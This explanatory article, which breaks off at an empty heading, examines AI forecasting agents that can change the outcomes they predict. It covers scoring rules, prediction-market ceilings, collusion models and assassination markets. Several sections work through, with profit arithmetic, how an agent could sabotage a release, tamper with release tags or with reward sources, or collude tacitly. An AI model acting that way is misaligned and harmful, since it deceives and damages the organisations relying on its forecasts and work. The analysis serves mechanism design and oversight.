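# AI forecasters that can change the outcomes they predict

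## Forecasters who can act: the problem and its vocabulary

Outcome manipulation means acting to make an event turn out the way one has forecast or bet. Suppose a software company wants to know whether its next release, due on Friday, will ship late. On Monday it asks an AI agent for a probability and promises to pay more the closer the answer is to what happens. The agent also fixes bugs and runs tests for the company, so it has access to the code. It can earn the money by studying the open bugs and estimating well. It can also forecast a delay and then cause one, by leaving a serious bug unfixed or by merging a change on Thursday night that breaks the build. The company's records will show an accurate forecast in either case.

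Human forecasters can also influence the outcomes they predict. In *Predicting Your Own Effort*, Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012) modelled a software worker who has private knowledge of how long a task will take and can also control how long it takes by working at full speed or slacking. One simple scheme they examine rewards the manager for an accurate estimate and gives the worker a score of twice the estimated time minus the actual time. For any given estimate, the worker scores higher by finishing sooner. But the worker and manager can both do well by agreeing on an inflated estimate. If a job needs ten days, estimating ten and finishing in ten gives the worker a score of ten. If they instead announce fifteen and the worker takes exactly fifteen, the worker scores fifteen and the manager still gets the full reward for accuracy. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) pointed to a more harmful case,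 in which an in-house prediction market on whether a product will launch successfully may give employees a reason to sabotage the product.

### How forecasters earn their reward

A prediction market is an exchange for event contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that a "Yes" contract typically pays $1 if a stated event happens before the contract expires and nothing if it does not, while a "No" contract does the reverse. People commonly read the price as a probability, so a "Yes" contract at $0.60 implies a 60% chance. Exchanges already list contracts on the release dates of video games and albums. If the agent in the example believes that the release has a 75% chance of being late, and "late" contracts trade at $0.60, it can expect to make 15 cents on each one it buys. Its buying pushes the public price up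 toward its private estimate.

Forecasting tournaments use scores instead of prices. Entrants assign probabilities to a list of questions, the organiser scores each forecast once the answer is known, and the scores determine a ranking and often a prize. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, and a Peer score compares it with other people's forecasts on the same question, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. Metaculus' *Introducing simpler fairer tournament scores* explains that the platform adds up each entrant's Peer scores, counting skipped questions as zero, and divides the prize pool among entrants with positive totals in proportion to the square of those totals. An entrant with 200 points therefore receives four times as much as one with 100. If the top scorer won everything, an exaggerated forecast could improve an entrant's chance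 of coming first. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) offers $175,000 a year to people who build forecasting bots, and in its spring 2026 season Metaculus counted 173 bots on 297 scored questions. One question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15.

Developers also reward forecasts while they train an AI model. The reward here is a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make behaviour that earned a high number more likely. Most of this work uses resolved questions, whose answers the developers already have. *AlphaBet* (2026), for instance, trains tool-using agents on such questions, with a penalty for the squared error of each forecast and a bonus for answers and tool calls in the right format.

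*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on questions that are still open. At eight in the evening, the system gives an agent a batch of questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F. The agent must search the web at least once before it gives a probability. Just over 24 hours later, the system looks up the answers on the websites the questions came from, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Because the questions are still open when the agent makes its forecasts, it could in principle influence the answers, which is impossible with questions that have already resolved. The *FutureWorld* agents had little means of doing so because they could only search. An agent with commit rights to the code that a question concerns would be better able to change the answer.

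### What a proper scoring rule guarantees

Tournaments and training both need a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. A common one is the Brier loss, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Here *f* is the forecast probability that the release ships late, and the outcome is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.75 has a loss of 0.0625 if the release is late and 0.5625 if it is on time. A lower loss is better, so training systems use the negative of the loss as the reward.

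The attraction of the Brier loss is that it makes honesty the best policy. If the forecaster really believes that the chance of a delay is *q*, the loss it should expect from reporting *f* is

*q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*² = (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term (*f* − *q*)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *f* equals *q*. The formula is therefore a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who cannot affect the event does best, on average, by reporting its true probability. A proper rule is strictly proper if no other report does as well. Many reasonable-looking formulas are not proper. For example, if the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believes the event is 75% likely does best by announcing 100%.

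The Brier loss is one of several strictly proper scoring rules. Another is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of one language model trained with different rules of this kind as the reward. On 965 new questions, all the trained versions had a better Brier score than the original model, and the versions trained on the Brier and logarithmic rules each scored best on the rule used to train them.

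Scoring rules can also be used to run a market. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) describes the standard design, the market scoring rule, which Robin Hanson introduced in 2003. Each trader replaces the current forecast with a new one and, once the outcome is known, receives the new forecast's score minus the score of the one it replaced. With the Brier rule, a trader who moves the probability of a late release from 0.60 to 0.75 gains 0.0975 if the release is late and loses 0.2025 if it is on time. A parameter, *b*, multiplies these amounts and so sets how much money a trader must risk to move the forecast. For any single trade considered alone, honest reporting still gives the trader the highest expected payoff.

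All of this assumes that the forecaster can report *q* but not change it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which assumes that neither the forecaster nor the principal can influence the event. The principal is the person or organisation that asks for the forecast and pays for it. Most later work makes the same assumption without stating it.

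The leftover term in the equation, *q*(1 − *q*), measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 when *q* is 0.5, 0.1875 when *q* is 0.75, and zero when the outcome is certain. A forecaster who can only watch can't change this term, but one with access to the code can shrink it. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that under every strictly proper rule, expected scores rise as outcomes become more extreme. The formula that rewards a spectator for honesty therefore also rewards a participant for making the outcome more certain. An agent could earn this extra reward by guaranteeing a delay or by guaranteeing an on-time release, which the company would welcome. Which outcome the agent favors, and whether it acts at all, depends on its stake and on what each action requires.

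Keeping influential people out might restore the assumption, but it would also exclude some well-informed traders. Chakraborty and Das (2014) observe in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* that influence is sometimes the reason a trader knows anything. A congressional staffer may have a better idea than the public how a key vote will go, and may also be able to sway it. Software releases are another of their examples, since the engineers who can delay a release are also the people worth asking about it.

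### Four kinds of conduct that look alike

Suppose the company runs an internal market on the release, and the agent buys many "late" contracts shortly before the delay becomes public. The trade alone does not show whether the agent caused the delay.

The agent may simply have known more than the others, because it alone had read the failing tests before it bought. Trading on inside information in this way may be unfair to the people on the other side and may breach a duty, but it does not change the release date, and it moves the price closer to the truth. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, call this informational risk and distinguish it from structural risk, where a participant trades on an event it has some power to influence. They add that under the main US anti-fraud rule for commodities, holding private information does not by itself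 make a trade unlawful. Generally, the trader must also have obtained or used the information deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source.

Price manipulation is trading to move the price away from what the evidence supports, without interfering with the event. Here the agent has no particular reason to expect a delay, but it buys "late" contracts to worry managers who watch the price, or in the hope of selling to traders who follow the move. Ban shows that this incentive exists even under proper scoring rules once someone can trade more than once. An expert who speaks both before and after the others may gain by misleading them, or by keeping quiet, the first time. The market also provides part of the defence, since anyone who knows better can profit by trading the other way.

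That defence does not work against outcome manipulation. If the agent bought "late" contracts and then broke the build, the high price was correct, and those who bet against it lost. The agent's knowledge of its own plans was also an unusual kind of inside information, which is one reason people confuse these categories.

Settlement is the procedure for declaring an event's outcome and paying the traders. Settlement manipulation means changing the measurement, report, price or ruling that decides a contract. Suppose a contract defines "late" by the timestamp on a release tag, the label that marks a finished version in the code repository. The software reaches customers on Friday evening as promised, but the agent holds back the tag until ten past midnight, so the contract pays out as if the release were late. An agent without access to the tag might try to persuade the person who rules on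 disputes to accept a strained interpretation of the terms.

US regulation already treats several of these as separate problems. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)* describes the duty of registered exchanges to prevent manipulation, price distortion and disruptions of cash settlement. In June 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal derivatives regulator, proposed a rule that lists weak settlement criteria, misuse of inside information and a particular risk of manipulation as separate reasons to reject a contract, according to the Congressional Research Service.

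A track record hardly helps in judging a forecaster in these four cases, because using inside information, breaking a build and doctoring a timestamp all produce excellent scores. Only price manipulation tends to produce a bad forecast.

### Three routes to a different outcome

A forecaster's reward depends on the recorded outcome, which the forecaster can change by causing the event directly, tampering with the measurement, or influencing people through the forecast itself.

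To change an outcome by acting on it, an agent needs the access to do so, or the money to hire someone who has it. Such actions include omissions. An agent that leaves a bug unfixed affects the release, just as one that plants a bug does, but the omission is much harder for an outsider to distinguish from ordinary bad work. Messages separate from the forecast are also actions, such as an email telling the engineers that the deadline no longer matters.

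Corrupting the measurement is the same thing as settlement manipulation, and it can be much easier than changing the event itself. Delaying a release may require getting past testers, reviewers and a release manager, while changing the tag takes a single command. Training has the same weakness. Han and colleagues take their outcomes from websites, so an agent that could alter what a website displayed could alter its own reward.

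The forecast itself can change the outcome when people read it and react. The agent reports an 80% chance of delay, the marketing team postpones the launch event, the engineers see no point in working the weekend, and the release slips. The same forecast could instead lead the manager to bring in extra staff and ship on time. Researchers call it performative prediction when publishing a forecast changes the probability of what it predicts. Hudson's examples are forecasts of inflation, crime and mortality, which affect what consumers, police and hospitals do.

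Unlike sabotage, this last route requires only an audience, so even an oracle AI, a system whose only job is to answer questions, can use it. It also requires no bad intent. The principal often wants the forecast to affect the outcome, since a company asks about delays in order to do something about them. The worry is that a forecaster might pick its answer for the reaction it will cause.

### Why AI raises the stakes

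In most organisations, different people forecast the release date, trade on it and have the access to break the build, so a scheme that needs all three would require them to conspire. A single AI agent can forecast, trade, write persuasive messages and run code. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, treat a forecaster's ability to act as a matter of degree. At the low end of their scale is a language model that can only output a probability. Further up are systems that search, call tools and delegate work to other systems. Xu, Tang and colleagues warn that broad tool permissions can turn a mistaken forecast into an unnecessary order or alert. They are concerned with accidents, but the same permissions would also be useful to an agent that acted deliberately.

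AI forecasters can make many predictions with little hardware. Han and colleagues ran their experiments on two graphics processors, with four attempts at each of 500 questions a day, or 2,000 forecasts daily. A human employee who sabotages a release to win a bet takes a personal risk for one payoff, and most would never consider it. Copies of one model share the habits they learned in training, so if training taught them that acting on events improves their score, the habit could appear in every deployment where the tools allowed it. Whether current systems have the skill and inclination to do this is a separate empirical question.

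## Working out when changing the outcome pays

### The break-even test

Breaking the build pays only if the delay earns the agent more than the sabotage costs. For a trader, checking this takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose the agent buys *N* "late" contracts at an average price of *p*, and an action that costs *C* would raise the probability of a late release to *q′*. The agent pays *Np* for the contracts and can expect to collect *Nq′*, so its expected profit is

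*N*(*q′* − *p*) − *C*.

If the agent buys 1,000 contracts at an average of 30 cents, each paying $1 if the delay happens, and spends $300 on sabotage that makes the delay certain, it makes a $400 profit. With only 100 contracts, it loses $230.

This is the profit on the whole scheme, including the purchase. If an agent already owns the contracts and the delay has probability *q* without interference, acting adds *N*(*q′* − *q*) − *C*. Even a trader who bought in good faith can therefore gain from sabotage. Suppose the agent paid 30 cents for each of its 1,000 contracts because it thought the chance of a delay was 50%. It can expect to make $200 by doing nothing, and sabotage would add another $200. A review of the purchase would find nothing wrong, because the agent was tempted to interfere only after buying.

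The cost *C* includes more than labour. *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counts the direct cost of the action, the expected cost of detection and punishment, and the cost of trading, which includes the price increase caused by the trader's own buying. The average price *p* already includes that increase. For a human engineer, the expected cost of punishment is usually the largest part. A 5% chance of losing a job worth $100,000 adds $5,000 to *C*. An AI agent has no salary to lose and may need only a few seconds to merge a bad change, so its *C* may be close to zero unless its developer or operator attaches a penalty.

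Borrowed money makes the test easier to pass, because sabotage often costs the same however large the bet is. Nechepurenko calculates the break-even leverage by dividing the total cost by the product of the trader's own capital and the increase in probability. If a trader has $200 and an action costs $300 and adds 80 percentage points, the trader needs a position 1.875 times its capital to break even. A larger position stops helping once each extra contract adds more in trading costs and risk of detection than in expected winnings.

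Nechepurenko does not estimate any of these quantities for real events, and most operators could not estimate them well either. It is therefore safer to use the test as a bound, by assuming that the trader can make the event certain at the lowest plausible cost.

### The ceiling in an automated market

A market scoring rule puts a limit on *N*(*q′* − *p*), because each contract costs more than the one before. Most such markets use the logarithmic version, which Hanson (2007) set out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. In the form that Chen and Pennock (2010) give in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, the market maker keeps a running total of the money traders have spent, as a function of the contracts they hold. For an event with two outcomes, it follows that buying *N* contracts from a starting price of *p* costs

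*b* ln(1 − *p* + *p*e^(*N*/*b*)).

A trader who can make the event certain will collect *N* dollars, so its profit is *N* minus this cost. The profit rises with every contract, since no contract ever costs as much as $1, but it rises more and more slowly. When *N* is very large, the 1 − *p* inside the logarithm hardly matters and the cost is close to *N* + *b* ln *p*. The profit therefore approaches, and never exceeds,

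*b* ln(1/*p*).

Suppose the company runs such a market on its release with *b* = 1,000, and "ships late" trades at 0.20. Suppose the agent can spend $300 either to sabotage the release and guarantee a delay, or to work late fixing the bugs and guarantee an on-time release. If it buys "ships late" contracts and causes the delay, it can earn up to 1,000 × ln 5, or $1,609, from trading. To profit from preventing the delay, it would have to buy "on time" contracts at 0.80, which could earn at most 1,000 × ln 1.25, or $223. After subtracting the $300, the agent can make up to about $1,309 from sabotage but would lose at least $77 by fixing the bugs.

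The two ceilings differ because the agent can buy the unlikely outcome cheaply. If "late" traded at 0.80, the ceilings would swap, and the agent could make up to $1,609 by getting the release out on time. But companies generally plan for success and expect it, so the cheap contract is often the one on failure. The ceiling is higher for rarer events. At a price of 0.01, it is $4,605.

Getting close to the ceiling takes a lot of money. The table shows what the agent would spend and earn in this market if it made the delay certain.

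| "Late" contracts bought | Price afterwards | Cost of the contracts | Profit before the $300 | Profit after the $300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $0.23 | $43 | $157 | −$143 |
| 392 | $0.27 | $92 | $300 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $0.40 | $295 | $705 | $405 |
| 3,584 | $0.90 | $2,080 | $1,504 | $1,204 |
| 5,981 | $0.99 | $4,382 | $1,599 | $1,299 |

If the company lets each trader hold at most 200 contracts, the agent can make only about $157 from the delay, so sabotage no longer pays. But two agents that each held 200 contracts and split the cost of one sabotage would together make about $306, slightly more than they spent.

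Most saboteurs cannot guarantee anything. If the agent can raise the probability only to *q′*, it does best to move the price to *q′* and stop, and its expected profit before costs is

*b*[*q′* ln(*q′*/*p*) + (1 − *q′*) ln((1 − *q′*)/(1 − *p*))].

Raising the chance of a delay from 20% to 60% is worth $382, less than a quarter of the ceiling. In this market, sabotage that costs $300 breaks even if it raises the chance of a delay to about 55%.

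The ceiling is proportional to *b*, and Chen and Pennock call setting *b* "more art than science". If it is too small, a few trades swing the price wildly, and if it is too large, the price barely responds. The risk of sabotage adds an upper bound, since causing the delay cannot pay if *b* is below *C*/ln(1/*p*), which is about 186 here. Hanson shows that if traders only find out the truth, the sponsor should expect to pay *b* times the entropy of the starting forecast, a measure of its uncertainty. That comes to $500 here, but a sponsor who looks only at this figure may miss the danger. It is a weighted average of $1,609 for a late release and $223 for an on-time one, and a saboteur can collect the larger sum every time.

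Hanson also shows that traders as a group can take no more from the market maker than one person could by making a single report. Splitting a purchase among a hundred copies of an agent therefore doesn't increase the maximum they can take from the market maker. But the rule limits only the market maker's losses, so the agent can also profit from other traders' losses. Suppose the agent pushes the price from 0.20 to 0.50, a well-meaning colleague who sees no reason for the rise sells it back down to 0.20, and the agent then buys again. The agent can make up to $2,526, of which $916 comes from the colleague.

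### Exchanges without a market maker

The large public exchanges use order books, which have no *b*. Prediction markets moved from automated market makers to order books once they had enough traders, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). An order book lists the prices and quantities at which people are willing to trade. Someone who can make an event certain can buy every contract offered below $1. The equivalent of the ceiling is therefore the gap between each price and $1, times the quantity offered at that price, added up over all those offers. If sellers offer 500 "late" contracts at 20 cents, 500 at 25 cents and 1,000 at 30 cents, a guaranteed delay is worth $1,475.

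It is important to count the orders at every price level, not just the best one. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, studied 600 markets on Polymarket, a large blockchain-based exchange. In the typical market, the best price level held only about 14% of the contracts available in the top ten levels. Trading was also relatively expensive for unlikely events. For contracts below 10 cents, the median gap between the best buying and selling prices was about 18% of the price, compared with 4% for contracts near even odds. This gap is a real obstacle for a forecaster with a small informational edge, but it would hardly matter to a saboteur. On a 5-cent contract, the gap is less than one cent, and the saboteur stands to make about 95 cents.

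A buyer can get more contracts than even the full list shows, because new sellers keep arriving. The buyer can leave an order open for weeks and buy from sellers who think the event is unlikely as they arrive.

### Forecasts paid by score

A forecaster rewarded by a scoring rule buys nothing, so the calculation starts from its expected score. For any fixed report *f*, this is *q*, the true probability that the release is late, times what *f* earns if it is late, plus (1 − *q*) times what *f* earns if it is on time. Plotted against *q*, the expected score is a straight line. A forecaster who knows *q* chooses the report whose line is highest at that point, so its best expected score follows the upper edge of all these lines. This edge can bend only upwards, so the best expected score is a convex function of *q*. A convex function on an interval is highest at one of the ends, which here are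 the points where the outcome is certain.

With the Brier rule, the curve is −*q*(1 − *q*), the leftover term from the Brier equation with its sign reversed. When the chance of a delay is 0.2, an honest forecaster expects a loss of 0.16, and making the delay either certain or impossible removes that loss. If the company pays the agent $1,000 times one minus the Brier loss, certainty raises the expected payment by $160, which is less than the cost of a $300 intervention. The intervention would pay if the company multiplied the score by more than $1,875.

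Convexity explains Hudson's point that every strictly proper rule has this problem. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that every strictly convex function yields a strictly proper scoring rule. The converse also holds, so a designer who wants a strict incentive for honesty can't avoid the convex curve.

An agent with limited influence, rather than complete control, does better by making the likely outcome more likely, which in this example means helping the release ship on time. Suppose it can raise the chance of a delay from 0.2 to at most 0.6. Doing so would increase its expected loss from 0.16 to 0.24, because it would be harder to predict whether there will be a delay. The agent would have to push the chance above 0.8 to reduce its loss, but lowering it below 0.2 by any amount reduces the loss straight away.

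That result depends on scoring the agent alone. Market scoring rules and Metaculus' Peer scores instead compare the agent's score with a benchmark's. If the benchmark forecast gives a 0.20 probability of a late release, its Brier loss is 0.64 when the release is late and 0.04 when it is on time. An agent that forecasts and guarantees a delay therefore beats the benchmark by 0.64, while one that forecasts and guarantees an on-time release beats it by only 0.04. Relative scores, like markets, reward the agent more for causing the outcome that was thought less likely.

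### When the forecast can no longer change

So far the forecaster has been free to choose its report to suit its plans. Once the deadline for forecasts has passed, its report is fixed, and its expected loss follows one of the straight lines. Suppose it honestly reported a 0.2 probability of a late release. Its loss will be 0.04 if the release is on time and 0.64 if it is late, so it does better if the outcome it called likely happens. Guaranteeing an on-time release would lower its expected loss from 0.16 to 0.04, a reduction of 0.12. Causing a delay would raise its expected loss to 0.64, an increase of 0.48.

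A forecaster that has honestly reported a probability *q* below one half can gain *q*(1 − 2*q*) by making sure that the event does not happen. The gain is at most 0.125, and it is zero at *q* = 0.5, where the forecaster has no reason to prefer either result. Closing the forecasts early therefore weakens the incentive and makes its direction predictable, but only if the forecaster had no plan to change the outcome when it reported. A forecaster that knew on Monday that it could break the build on Thursday would report 100% on Monday.

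Market traders are in a different position once they have traded. Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game* (2016), prove for their model that a trader who has raised the price wants a high outcome and one who has lowered it wants a low outcome, whatever anyone else does and whichever outcome the trader thinks is more likely. Suppose the release market stands at 0.20 and the agent honestly puts the chance of a delay at 35%. It buys 767 contracts and moves the price to 0.35. It still expects the release to be on time, but it now gains $560 from a delay and loses $208 otherwise. By the break-even test, guaranteeing the delay adds 767 × 0.65, or $499, to its expected profit. This exceeds the $300 cost, so an honest trade that improved the forecast has given the agent a reason to cause a delay.

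### Rankings, prizes and outside interests

Tournament entrants often care more about their rank than their score. If an intervention costs *C* and raises the chance of winning a prize worth *V* from *w* to *w′*, the entrant's expected gain is *V*(*w′* − *w*) − *C*. With a $10,000 prize, a $300 intervention breaks even if it adds three percentage points to the chance of winning.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated how much an entrant could gain by misreporting alone. They put a perfect forecaster, who knew the true distribution behind every question, into a five-question tournament with 30 other entrants. Reporting honestly, it finished in the top three 13.46% of the time. Optimally distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. If a top-three finish won $10,000, those gains would be worth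 roughly $270 and $380. In tournaments with more than about ten questions, distorting a single forecast helped considerably less, since one lucky guess counts for less.

Sempere and Lawsen also simulated tournaments with ten yes-or-no questions. The most successful strategy for reaching the top five was to forecast skillfully on nine questions and change the forecast closest to 50% to 0% or 100% at random. Honest skilled forecasters came last of the four groups, behind even the unskilled ones, some of whom got lucky. No one in the simulations could change an outcome, but the result suggests that an entrant would want to control the question with the randomly chosen forecast. Forecasting 0% or 100% on a question with even odds gives an expected Brier loss of 0.5, and controlling the outcome removes all of it. This reduction is four times the most that an honest forecaster can gain by controlling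 an outcome after the forecasts close.

Ranking forecasters against each other can reward a forecaster for an outcome that worsens its own score. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters competing for one prize, who believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the one at 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen. That forecaster can improve its chances by reporting more than 90%. If it can influence the event, it can instead report honestly and then prevent the event. Its Brier loss is then 0.64 rather than 0.04, but it wins because its rival's loss is 0.81. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition that picks its winner without randomness can give every entrant a strict incentive to be honest.

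Entrants take these incentives into account. The winner of a 2017 Kaggle competition to predict college basketball games told the organisers that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, and then looked for the entry most likely to win a prize. Sharing the prize money more widely weakens these incentives but doesn't remove them. Metaculus pays entrants in proportion to the square of their total points, so ten extra points are worth about twice as much to an entrant with 200 points as to one with 100.

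The details of a scoring formula can also change how much a forecaster gains by causing an event. As of 2021, Good Judgment Open and similar platforms averaged a forecaster's Brier loss over the time a question was open, and gave full weight to questions that ended early. Sempere and Lawsen consider a question that has a 10% chance of resolving "yes" within two weeks and otherwise resolves "no" after a year. Under this formula, the best report for the first two weeks is 74%, even though the forecaster believes the chance is 10%. A forecaster who can trigger the event in the second week can report 100% and avoid an expected loss of about 0.026. Sempere and Lawsen propose a correction in which an early ending counts only for the time that has passed, which lowers this gain to about 0.003.

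Timing alone may give a forecaster a reason to prefer one outcome. Sempere and Lawsen quote an entrant forecasting whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against a large technology company. The entrant wrote that a "yes" could bring a lot of points soon, whereas a "no" would take about five years to arrive, and by then the points would no longer matter. Sempere and Lawsen add that reputation may be worth more than any prize the platform pays, and that forecasters can choose which of their results to publicise.

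The calculation should also include interests outside the forecast. The agent in the earlier example would make a net profit of $1,309 from sabotage. An engineer in the same position who will receive a $2,000 bonus if the release is on time would instead lose $291, because causing the delay gives up an 80% chance of the bonus, worth an expected $1,600. Someone who works for a competitor, or who has promised a customer that the old version will stay in use, would benefit from the delay as well as making the market profit. Outside interests can also lead to price manipulation. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues study a trader who cares about a decision and distorts the forecast that the decision-maker will use.

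### When several traders can influence the outcome

In a real company, many of the people trading on a release also work on it. Their efforts to change the outcome might cancel out, since every contract has someone on the other side. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) tested this idea in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, using what they believed was the first formal model of the problem.

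In their model, employees trade on whether a project will meet its deadline. They start with different opinions, have private evidence and dislike risk. Each chooses how many contracts to hold and how hard to push the project towards success or failure. A push raises or lowers the log-odds of success, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). Harder pushes cost more. Everyone knows that the others can push too. The traders also take the market price as given, as if each were too small to move it. Ottaviani and Sørensen admit that this assumption may be unrealistic, but it separates outcome manipulation from price manipulation.

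The optimists buy contracts on success and work to bring it about, while the pessimists bet on failure and work against the project. Much of this effort is wasted because the two sides offset each other, though not completely. With two equally risk-averse traders, the net push favours success when the price is below one half and failure when it is above, because the same push has more effect near a probability of 50%. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 62%, but a probability of 10% to only about 15%. When success looks unlikely, the optimist's belief is closer to 50%, so the optimist sees more benefit in pushing. The net push never outweighs the traders' evidence, so it makes an unlikely success more likely, but never more likely than failure.

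The price in this model still works as a probability. It combines the traders' average starting opinion with all their private evidence and all their efforts to change the outcome. A manager can read it as a sensible forecast of what will happen given that the market exists, but not as a neutral measurement of how the project would have gone without the market. Ottaviani and Sørensen warn that this interpretation depends on the particular form of risk aversion they assumed. With other preferences, they expect manipulation to bias the price as well.

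Chakraborty and Das drop the assumption that traders are too small to move the price, and they reach a less benign result. Their model, published in a short version in 2014 and a fuller one in 2016, has two players, Alice and Bob. Each receives a private signal of 0 or 1. For a software release, the signal could represent whether an engineer believes their share of the work can be ready. Alice trades first, in a market that uses a scoring rule and opens at 0.50. Bob may trade after her, but with some known probability he stays out. Both then cast a vote of 0 or 1, which represents whether they do their part, and the contract pays the average of the two votes. Anyone who trades tries to maximise expected profit. If Bob does not trade, he votes honestly.

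Bob can tell from Alice's trade how she will vote, because she always wants the outcome to move in the direction she pushed the price. He can therefore work out the result before he trades. Suppose the market uses the logarithmic rule and Alice raises the price. If she stops below 0.80, Bob does best by pushing the price to 1 and voting the same way as her. If she goes above 0.80, too little profit is left for him on her side, so he moves the price back to 0.50 and votes against her. At exactly 0.80, he makes the same profit either way. Chakraborty and Das calculate that the threshold is 0.75 for the quadratic rule and 0.7275 for the spherical rule.

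The game has two types of equilibrium, depending on how likely Bob is to trade. When he is likely to trade, he and Alice collude without communicating. Alice moves the price to the threshold, toward the outcome she thinks Bob would vote for if he were honest, and Bob moves it the rest of the way to 0 or 1. Under the logarithmic rule, Alice takes 67.81% of the profit and Bob takes 32.19%. In a market with *b* = 1,000 and a starting price of 0.50, that is $470 for Alice and $223 for Bob, which together make up the maximum possible profit of $693. Under the quadratic rule, Alice's share rises to 75%.

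When Bob is very likely to stay out, Alice has to predict an honest vote, and she sets the price at the outcome she expects. If the two signals are related, an observer can work out her private signal from that price, although she may not vote according to it. This informative equilibrium holds only when Bob's chance of staying out is above a threshold, which lies between about 80% and 100% depending on the scoring rule and Alice's beliefs. In one case under the quadratic rule, the pair collude unless Bob is more than about 95% likely to stay out.

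In the collusive equilibrium, Alice's trade moves the price to a fixed number that shows only which way she thinks Bob's signal leans. If Bob then trades, the final price is exactly right. A manager would see a perfect forecast, but it would reflect what the two engineers had tacitly settled on, and Bob's knowledge of whether the work could be ready would not have affected it.

Chakraborty and Das chose two players with equal control over the outcome as a near-worst case. They expect the incentive to change the outcome to be weak when each person has little effect on it. They also sketch an extension in which people who don't trade help decide the outcome. This version still has two types of equilibrium, but Bob's private signal now affects what he does, so the collusive prices carry some information.

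Dishonest votes also cost nothing in their model, although breaking a build usually has a cost. Bob is indifferent at the threshold, so even a small cost of voting against his own signal would lead him to vote honestly, unless Alice stopped earlier and left him a larger share. A cost of $300 would exceed the $223 he makes from colluding in the *b* = 1,000 market.

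## Assassination markets and the choice of which events to list

The break-even test applies to a contract that is already on offer, but whoever runs the market can also decline to offer it. If the market doesn't list "late" contracts, nobody can use them to profit from a late release. The company would also lose its forecast, though, which matters for a software release. The case for refusing is much stronger when the event is someone's death, and people have argued over such contracts for about thirty years.

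### Jim Bell's proposal

In 1995 Jim Bell, an American engineer, began posting an essay called "Assassination Politics" on the internet. The Diff's *Death Markets*, a newsletter essay, describes Bell as a crypto-anarchist who wanted a decentralised campaign against officials he considered tyrants, including tax collectors. He proposed letting people bet anonymously on the date a named person would die. Whoever picked the right date would win the pool.

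Suppose 1,000 people each stake $20 on the date of a person's death. If the person dies within the year, an entrant who picked a day at random has roughly a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A killer can choose the date and then forecast it, so winning the $20,000 doesn't depend on luck.

Ordinary murder for hire requires a payer and an agreement, and the police can look for both. Bell's pool has no single payer and no agreement with the killer. Each stake is too small to hire anyone, no contributor has to know who the killer is, and every contributor can describe the payment as a losing bet. The combined stakes still work as a bounty.

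A simple event contract can have the same effect. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a named official dies this year, and sellers offer 100,000 of them at 2 cents each. The sellers are betting that the official will live, and many may hope so. But a killer who bought all the contracts would make $98,000 from the sellers when the official died. Someone else who wanted the official dead could add to the reward by selling more contracts, expecting to lose the bet.

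Bell's argument establishes that the incentive exists, but not how many people would act on it. The Diff replies that murder is already a serious crime, so the market adds only a small inducement, much as the cash in people's wallets gives strangers a modest reason to attack them. In the break-even test, the expected punishment is an enormous deterrent for almost everyone. But an open market is dangerous even if only one person responds, such as someone who already wants the official dead or doesn't fear prison.

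### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2003 the Policy Analysis Market turned this into a national controversy in the US. The project, funded by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, would have let traders forecast events in the Middle East. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) reports that its subjects included regime stability, coups and assassinations, and that one example presented to Congress was a biological weapons attack on Israel. Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project on July 28, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before trading had begun.

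The economist Joseph Stiglitz wrote at the time that traders could have profited from an attack by North Korea or the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Tom Daschle, who led the Democrats in the Senate, said that the program "could provide an incentive to actually commit acts of terrorism." Critics also worried that a terrorist could mislead American officials by manipulating the prices they were watching.

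Robin Hanson, the economist who introduced market scoring rules, helped design the project and has defended it since. He has said that the planned contracts mostly concerned broad measures, such as political stability and military activity in eight countries, and that the notorious examples came from a sample screen on the project's website. He also argued that the stakes would have been too small to motivate anyone to commit an attack, that attackers already had other ways to profit from harm, and that the information could help prevent attacks.

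### Hanson's replies and the evidence

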